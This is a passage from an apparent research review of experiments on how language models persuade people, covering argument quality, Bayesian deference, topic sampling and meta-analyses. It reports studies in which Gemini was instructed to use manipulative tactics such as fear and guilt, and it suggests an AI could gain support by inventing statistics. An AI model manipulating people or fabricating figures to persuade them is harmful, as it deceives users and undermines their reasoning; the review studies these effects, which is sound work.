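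People most likely responded to apparent reasons that they couldn't check. Someone who hears during a conversation that hospital waiting times fell by 12 percent usually can't tell whether that is true. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle quotes the ideal of citizens yielding to the "unforced force of the better argument" and points out that this works only if citizens can consider reliable information. A person who accepts the figure and becomes more favorable to the government's health policy has responded to a reason, and has reasoned well if the model deserved to be believed.

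Even a person who trusts every claim an AI makes should be wary of treating the number of claims as evidence. A long list of facts is good evidence for a policy only if the policy's opponents would struggle to produce an equally long one. A language model can usually find 20 facts for either side, and in both of the 2025 elections it moved people about 5 points toward whichever candidate it supported. People who have learned from human arguments that the side with more facts is usually right may give an AI's list too much weight.

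### Adding weak arguments to a strong one

The four experiments in *The paradox of argument strength* suggest that extra claims don't always make a message more persuasive, so a persuader may have reason to leave some out. Participants read either one strong argument for a proposal or the same argument preceded by three or four weak ones, then rated the proposal from 1 to 5.

| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With weak arguments added |
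|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural center | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Rerouting a railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Annual health checks for young adults | 3.56 | 3.11 |

In the last three experiments, the weak arguments made the message less persuasive. For the health check, the strong argument was early detection of heart disease, and one weak argument was that the visit would break up the daily routine. A third group read the strong argument with three moderately good ones, such as tips on diet, and rated the health check at 4.07, higher than the other two groups did. The researchers think that people average the arguments when some are clearly weak and add them up when all are reasonably good. On that account, the weak arguments for the cultural center helped because readers didn't find them very weak.

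The evidence for dilution is moderate. Each group had between 36 and 62 people, and the researchers used one-sided tests. A two-sided test of the railway result gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. Across the last three experiments combined, weak arguments reduced support by an estimated 0.39 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.60. Including the cultural center result lowers the estimate to 0.19, and the interval then reaches zero.

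These results seem to conflict with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, but both make sense if most of an AI's claims strike people as at least moderately good. Readers can see that a break from routine is a poor reason for a medical examination, but not that a precise statistic is false. An AI might therefore gain support by adding an invented figure, even though adding a true but trivial point might lose it support.

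Averaging would also make argument quality much harder to study in long conversations. Suppose researchers tell a model to open with either a strong argument, rated 4.5 out of 5, or a weak one, rated 1.5. The model then makes nine more arguments, all rated 3. People who average all ten would rate the conversation 3.15 with the strong opening and 2.85 with the weak one. The difference has shrunk from 3 points to 0.3, so detecting it would take about a hundred times as many people. The researchers would probably report a null result even though participants had judged every argument correctly.

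Researchers can avoid this by controlling the quality of everything the model says, and by having coders grade whole transcripts instead of relying on the instructions. They should also vary the order of weak and strong arguments, since the weak ones came first in all four experiments. The topics in those experiments were also unfamiliar, and participants had little at stake in them. Live conversations add another complication, because a participant can spend the remaining time on the model's weakest point.

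### If argument quality truly made no difference

Suppose a study has dealt with all these problems, and the true difference between strong and weak arguments is zero. This result would be the strongest support for the non-rational reading, but the reading still doesn't follow from it.

Suppose someone is 50 percent sure that a bridge is safe, and an engineer says it is. The person thinks this engineer is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the bridge is safe. The engineer would therefore call a safe bridge safe 80 percent of the time and an unsafe one safe 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the bridge is safe are multiplied by 80 / 20 = 4. They rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80 percent.

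The engineer also gives an argument about steel. If the person knows nothing about steel, and thinks the engineer would sound just as convincing when wrong, the argument multiplies the odds by 1. The person ends at 80 percent whether the argument is brilliant or terrible, so the argument-quality effect is zero even though every step was rational.

Someone who could judge the argument would do better. Suppose the engineer gives good arguments two thirds of the time when right and one third of the time when wrong. A good argument then doubles the odds that the engineer is right to 8 to 1, or 89 percent, and a bad one halves them to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. The argument-quality effect is therefore 22 percentage points. The first person showed no effect only because they lacked the knowledge to judge the argument.

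Deferring like this is reasonable only if the trust is warranted. If the engineer is right 80 percent of the time, people who defer will be 80 percent sure and right 80 percent of the time, which is about as well as someone who knows nothing about bridges can do. If the engineer is right only half the time, the same people will still be 80 percent sure but wrong half the time. An experiment that varies only the arguments gives the same result in both cases.

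In most persuasion experiments, trust in the AI's opinion is misplaced because researchers choose at random which side it will take. A chatbot's support for Carney is therefore no evidence that Carney is the better candidate. But participants may not know this. Lin and colleagues told participants in their American experiment that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental", and explained afterward that it had instructions to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025), however, reports that participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. People who thought the AI was a neutral adviser had some reason to give weight to its opinion, but those who knew it was an advocate had none, since it would have taken the same side whatever the truth.

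Simple deference can't explain the conspiracy dialogues. They still worked when people knew that the AI aimed to change their minds, and they failed when it offered no counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that they also worked when people thought the AI was a human, so they didn't depend on a special faith in machines. But someone who wouldn't take the AI's word for a conclusion may still take its word for each fact. With that kind of trust, removing the facts would make the dialogues much less persuasive, but using false facts would make little or no difference.

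### When better arguments win for other reasons

A positive argument-quality effect is ambiguous too, since people who judge by appearances may prefer the stronger version only because it is longer or better written.

Facts can also persuade people by their appearance. An online summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* says the election chatbots persuaded people through the "central route", where people weigh the arguments. That may be right, but a message full of names and figures also looks as if an expert wrote it, and Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment suggests that the number of arguments impresses some people, whatever the quality. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the length and the number of facts constant and make half of the facts irrelevant. In a conversation about the economy, for instance, the model could give precise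 figures about Carney's schooling instead of his policies. If persuasion hardly fell, the facts had persuaded people mostly by their appearance.

A positive effect also doesn't show whether people moved by the right amount. Suppose strong arguments raise support by 12 points and weak ones by 8, although the weak ones are so bad that they shouldn't have raised it at all. The effect is 4 points, which would be highly significant in a large study, but two thirds of the persuasion would have happened without a good argument.

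### What the test is good for

Defenders of the test can concede all of this and still worry about a true zero effect. If strong and weak arguments persuade equally well, a persuader gains nothing by having a good case. Even people who reasonably defer to a source that is right 80 percent of the time are safe only while it stays that reliable, and they wouldn't notice from its arguments if it got worse.

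This is a good reply, and it suggests treating the test as a measure of how exposed people are to bad arguments. A null result can be strong evidence of exposure. A study with 90 percent power would produce a null result 10 percent of the time if readers weigh the arguments and 95 percent of the time if they don't. Researchers who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should therefore be about 90 percent sure, after a null result, that readers didn't weigh the arguments. They still wouldn't know what the readers did instead.

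To find that out, researchers can vary the reliability of the source as well as the quality of the arguments, and tell participants how often the source has been right. The table shows what three kinds of reader would believe if they all started at 50 percent. The reliable source is right 80 percent of the time, and the unreliable source is right 50 percent of the time. The 70 percent in the last row is arbitrary.

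| Reader | Reliable source, strong argument | Reliable source, weak argument | Unreliable source, strong argument | Unreliable source, weak argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to the source | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighs the source and the argument | 89% | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Responds only to a confident tone | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first and last readers both show no argument-quality effect, so they would look the same in an ordinary experiment. But only the last fits the non-rational interpretation, because the first moves 30 points less when the source is unreliable, while the last moves just as much.

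Real people may fit different rows depending on what they can find out. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's record affected its success only when students learned the correct answers after each conversation. People who discuss immigration or taxes with a chatbot rarely get feedback like that, so even those willing to adjust their trust may have no basis for doing so.

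## One model, several subjects and countries: why a result on one topic may not carry over

Researchers usually test persuasion on one or two subjects, such as a proposed exam or immigration policy, and draw conclusions about persuasion in general. Those conclusions may not hold for other subjects or countries. In a large Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues tested the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, on three subjects in three countries, and its advantage over static information cards ranged from very large to slightly negative.

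### Policies, funds and supplements

The project consisted of nine studies with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each person dealt with one subject:

- In the policy studies, people considered one of three policies from their own country, such as ending tax breaks for private schools in the UK.
- In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, both of which the researchers had invented.
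- In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which worked better but had worse side effects.

About a third of the participants flipped through cards that favored one side. The rest talked with Gemini for at least five turns. The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal in all of these conversations. In half of them, they told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other half, they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

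The researchers counted a belief as "strengthened" if someone who started out neutral or leaning toward the favored side moved at least halfway from their starting point to that end of the scale. They counted it as "flipped" if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | AI with only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
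|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy | Flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Compared with the cards, the manipulative version of Gemini multiplied the odds of a strengthened belief by 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in policy and 1.04 in health. The finance figure is about 3.3 times the policy figure (95 percent interval 2.3 to 4.6), so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

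Differences between the cards are a better explanation for why the manipulative AI's advantage over them was greatest in finance. The AI strengthened beliefs in roughly similar shares of people on all three subjects, and the share was lowest in finance. For the cards, the share ranged from 17 percent in finance to 58 percent in health. The researchers had presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, and they suspect that people found these more appealing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Every participant received some information, so we can't tell from the study how many people would have strengthened their beliefs without any.

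The cards don't explain everything, because Gemini also flipped more people in finance than in the other two subjects. Participants in the health studies rated Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues think its safeguards on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

The studies also measured behavior. In the finance studies, 62 percent of people invested a small bonus in their chosen strategy after talking with the manipulative AI, compared with 52 percent after the cards. In the policy studies, 15 percent donated part of a bonus to a campaign group after talking with the AI, compared with 12 percent after the cards. Only the investment difference was significant. The interval for donations runs from practically no effect to a 58 percent increase in the odds, so the effect could still be sizable.

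The research Google DeepMind announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) shows that a model can do well on one subject and badly on another. King concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another, but three subjects are too few to tell whether models that persuade people about money also tend to persuade them about politics.

### Differences between countries

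Country was related to all four outcomes (the two belief measures and two kinds of action) on all three subjects. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12. (The article's text gives 14 comparisons between the UK and the US, but its table has 12.)

These tests combine people who talked with Gemini and people who saw the cards, so they can't show that Gemini's influence differed between countries. If 30 percent of people in one country donate after either the AI or the cards, and 10 percent do in another, the countries differ even though the AI has no more effect than the cards in either. A proper test would compare the gap between AI and cards across countries.

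The policy studies also used different topics in different countries. British and American participants shared only one policy, on live facial recognition, while Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the rights of gig workers. People in India may have responded differently because of where they live or because of the topics they read about.

### A change in instructions that mattered only sometimes

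Akbulut and colleagues show that an AI's influence varies with the setting. They don't show that the effect of argument quality varies, because they never gave people better and worse reasons for the same conclusion. The closest they come is comparing two versions of Gemini that argued in different ways about the same subject and with the same goal.

In the policy studies, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of Gemini's replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 percent but did not significantly change people's beliefs. In the health studies, the same kind of instruction raised the share of people who flipped from 41 to 55 percent. A study of policy alone would therefore have missed the effect found in health.

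The instruction multiplied the odds of a flip by 1.15 in policy and 1.79 in health. The second figure is about 1.6 times the first, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.2, so the effect probably differs between the two subjects. The instruction may have changed what Gemini wrote about supplements more than what it wrote about policies, but the reason is unclear because the researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations.

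### One topic and one pair of texts

The result of an argument-quality experiment can depend on the particular texts researchers choose as well as the topic. Suppose a study compares two texts supporting a tax on sugary drinks. The strong text cites a fall in sales in Mexico after a similar tax, the weak text quotes a dentist who likes the idea, and both persuade people equally. Readers may have ignored the quality of the arguments, or they may trust dentists and think Mexico is too different from their own country. With only one pair of texts, the researchers can't separate the effect of quality from the effects of other differences between the texts. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because the study still uses the same two texts.

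O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, compare such experiments to a study of sex differences that examines one man and one woman. The results might be very accurate for that pair and still be weak evidence about men and women in general.

Many Labs 3 has the same limitation. Its 20 sites found similar argument-quality effects, but they all used the same arguments for the same exam. Their agreement is evidence that the result doesn't depend much on which students take part, but it doesn't show whether other arguments would have had similar effects.

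A simple model separates the sources of variation:

observed effect = average effect + topic deviation + text deviation + sampling error

The average effect is the advantage of strong arguments across all the topics and texts of interest. The topic deviation is how far the effect on this topic is from that average, and the text deviation is how far the effect of this pair of texts is from that of other pairs on the same topic. Sampling error comes from testing a limited number of people. It is the only one of the four terms that shrinks as more people are tested and that an ordinary confidence interval covers.

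Suppose strong arguments have an average advantage of 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the true effects on different topics follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Zero is then one standard deviation below the average, so about 16 percent of topics have a true effect of zero or less. About 12 percent have a true effect within half a point of zero. A large enough study of one of these topics could pass even a strict equivalence test, although strong arguments are more persuasive on most topics.

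The opposite mistake is also possible. If the average effect were zero and topics varied just as much, strong arguments would have an advantage of at least 2 points on about 16 percent of topics. A researcher who happened to pick one of those topics would find a real effect that doesn't generalize.

### More topics instead of more people

Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024) point out in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling* that political scientists often develop a theory about policy attitudes in general and then test it on one policy. They propose sampling topics much as researchers sample people. Clifford and Rainey describe in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs* how to run many versions of an experiment in parallel and combine the results.

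The table shows how much this helps in the invented example. It gives the standard error of the estimated average effect, including the error from choosing particular topics and texts. The example assumes a standard deviation of 1 point between pairs of texts on the same topic, and 15 points between people's opinions after adjusting for a pre-test.

| Design | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | 100,000 people |
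|---|---|---|---|
| One topic, one pair of texts | 2.43 | 2.26 | 2.24 |
| One topic, ten pairs | 2.24 | 2.05 | 2.03 |
| Ten topics, one pair each | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 50 topics, one pair each | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 50 topics, four pairs each | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

A study of 1,000 people and 50 topics estimates the average effect more than twice as precisely as a study of 100,000 people and one topic. Writing more texts about the same topic barely improves the estimate, because the effect varies more between topics than between texts on the same topic.

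Large studies of a single topic can be especially misleading about the average effect across topics and texts. With 1,000 people, one topic and one pair of texts, the usual 95 percent interval would contain that average about 56 percent of the time. With 10,000 people, this would fall to about 21 percent, because the interval narrows but stays centered on the effect for that topic and those texts. The larger study is still better for estimating the effect of that particular pair of texts.

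Four pairs of texts per topic improve the average only slightly over one pair. But with only one pair, researchers can't tell whether an unusual result comes from the topic or the texts. If four pairs about rent control all show no effect and four about school meals all show a large one, the topics probably differ. If results vary as much within each topic as between topics, the texts are the more likely cause.

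With 10,000 people and 50 topics, only 200 people read about each topic, so each topic's result is noisy and many would be nonsignificant. Counting the significant ones would repeat the mistake of counting significant sites in Many Labs 3. A hierarchical model avoids this by jointly estimating the average effect, its variation between topics and the effect on each topic. It moves each topic's result toward the average, and moves noisier results further. In the example with four pairs per topic, if strong arguments did 3 points worse than weak ones on one topic, the model would estimate the true effect there as about −0.3 points, because a result that extreme is probably due in large part to chance.

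Researchers also need to decide which topics they want to generalize to. They could list every bill a parliament debated in the past year and choose 50 at random. If they instead choose topics on which they expect argument quality to matter, they will need fewer people to find an effect, but the average effect they find will be higher than the average across all the topics. Choosing topics this way can be reasonable in a first study meant only to establish that the effect exists.

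A comparison between AI and human persuaders should use the same topics for both. Suppose argument quality matters unusually little for immigration, whoever is arguing. If both argue about immigration, subtracting one persuader's argument-quality effect from the other's cancels this out. If the AI argues about immigration and the humans argue about exams, the difference between topics could look like a difference between AI and humans.

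### Average effects and the next topic

A prediction interval gives the range in which the effect on a new topic is likely to fall, while a confidence interval shows only the uncertainty about the average effect. Suppose the study with 10,000 people, 50 topics and four pairs per topic finds an average effect of 2 points. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1.2 to 2.8, so strong arguments do better on average. The prediction interval for a new topic would run from about −2.1 to 6.1. Testing more people and topics would shrink the confidence interval toward a single point, but the prediction interval would stay nearly 8 points wide because the effect differs from topic to topic.

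O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated both intervals for 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or use humor. They reanalyzed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 people. The average difference was typically a correlation of about 0.10, or Cohen's *d* of about 0.2. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative effects.

One of these choices was between strong and weak arguments. The data came from a meta-analysis by Carpenter that covered 13 comparisons with 1,684 people. Converted to Cohen's *d*, the average advantage of strong arguments was 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.56 and a prediction interval from −0.17 to 0.97. Argument quality therefore matters on average, but a new study could find a very large advantage for strong arguments or a small one for weak arguments. The published figures imply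 that the true effect would be zero or less in about 8 percent of new studies.

Thirteen comparisons give only a rough estimate of how much effects vary. They also differed in ways other than topic and text, such as how involved the readers were, so the interval doesn't isolate variation between topics. The amount of evidence in a message had a more dependable effect. Messages with more evidence had an average advantage of about 0.46, with a prediction interval entirely above zero (0.08 to 0.86). This may be partly because the estimate rests on 31 comparisons, and more data make a prediction interval more precise.

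Specifying conditions, such as a particular audience or type of message, rarely made effects consistent in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review. They looked at 93 averages for a single condition and 214 for combinations of two, and at least 97 percent of the prediction intervals in each group included zero. They acknowledge that the meta-analyses may have recorded the wrong conditions, since reviewers can only use what the original articles report.

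If effects vary this much, one study's null result for arguments about high-speed rail and another's clear effect for arguments about school taxes could both be correct.

### Averages in AI research

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favor of the models, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Because these studies compared persuaders, the null result is not direct evidence about whether strong arguments persuade more than weak ones.

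The meta-analysis reports an *I*² of 76 percent, meaning that about three quarters of the variation in the results was beyond what chance would produce. O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that many people misread this statistic. Because it is a proportion, it can't show how far apart the effects are. If every study had a very large sample, chance would produce almost no variation, and *I*² could be close to 100 percent even if the effects barely differed.

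A prediction interval is more informative here. If the 12 comparisons were about equally precise, the published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations. So even though the average is close to zero, a new comparison could favor either humans or AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a large difference in this field.

Hölbling and colleagues looked for the source of this variation. The type of model, the subject, and the format (a conversation or a single message) made no significant difference when tested separately. Together they explained 82 percent of the variation between studies and reduced *I*² to 36 percent. But the researchers estimated six numbers from 12 results in this analysis, and they warn that it may have fitted chance patterns. One possible sign of this is that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came out as more persuasive than the newer GPT-4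 models after adjustment, although they had done slightly worse before it.

The average is also out of date, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that newer systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters in experiments with 18,978 conversations. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and reply length, so the result of a contest between AI and humans depends on its rules as well as on the model.

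### Fifty topics from a language model

Few researchers have used many topics, partly because writing the texts takes a long time. Fifty topics with four pairs each require 400 texts. A language model can draft these in an afternoon, so checking them is now the slow part. Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier study of 707 political issues shows that AI experiments can include many topics.

A model can undermine such a design by weakening arguments in the same way each time. If it always hedges, for instance, all 200 pairs compare confident writing with hesitant writing. Part of each text deviation is then the same, so the deviations no longer cancel out.

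Suppose the argument-quality effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 1 point because the models have different habits. In the largest design with 10,000 people, this raises the standard error from 0.42 to about 1.08, and more texts from the same model cannot bring it below 1. Dividing the texts among four models reduces it to about 0.65 if their habits differ, but models trained on similar data may share many habits.

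Researchers could therefore include some pairs written by people and check whether those pairs give similar results. They could also choose the flaws themselves, use the model only to turn them into readable prose, and have coders look for differences that recur across topics.

### Why topics might differ

Prior knowledge is one reason a result on one topic may not carry over to another. Someone who follows housing policy may know that a study of rent control ignored new construction, while most readers would miss the flaw. The truth advantage in the experiments by Jones and colleagues was also larger when people had felt confident in their answers. But people who know a lot about a topic may have already heard all the good arguments. A strong argument then changes their beliefs little, so the argument-quality effect can be small.

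Strong and weak arguments can also produce similar results when people's opinions are fixed. Few people will change their minds about abortion after one message, however good it is, so both kinds of argument will produce changes close to zero. The funds in the DeepMind studies were invented, which may help explain why Gemini moved people so easily in finance. It can't be the whole explanation, because the supplements were invented too, and Gemini had little or no advantage over the cards in health.

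On some topics, people may care less about the reasons than about which party supports a policy. If readers know that their party opposes a carbon tax, a better argument for the tax may not be much more persuasive to them. A similar improvement in an argument for a food label rule could persuade them more if the parties have no known position on the rule.

Topics also differ in whether readers can check the claims. People can work out a probability puzzle with pencil and paper, so a careful reader may catch a bad argument, but they usually can't check a statistic during a conversation. On the same topic, adding logical errors to an argument could therefore make it much less persuasive, even if adding false statistics made no difference.

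With three subjects, researchers can't tell these explanations apart, because finance, health and policy differ in all of these ways and many others. With 50, they can have a separate group rate each topic for familiarity, strength of opinion, party conflict and how easy the claims are to check, and then see which ratings predict the argument-quality effect. In the example with 10,000 people and four pairs per topic, they would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a factor that explained a third of the variation between topics, but would usually miss one that explained a tenth.

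The issues on which parties disagree most tend to be the ones people know best, so even 50 topics can't fully separate the effects of party loyalty and prior knowledge. Researchers could randomize some of these causes within a topic, by telling half of the readers which party supports the food-labeling rule, or by teaching half of them how to recognize a misleading comparison before they read the arguments. If the difference in persuasion between strong and weak arguments is smaller among readers who were told the party's position, party loyalty explains at least some of the null results on partisan issues.
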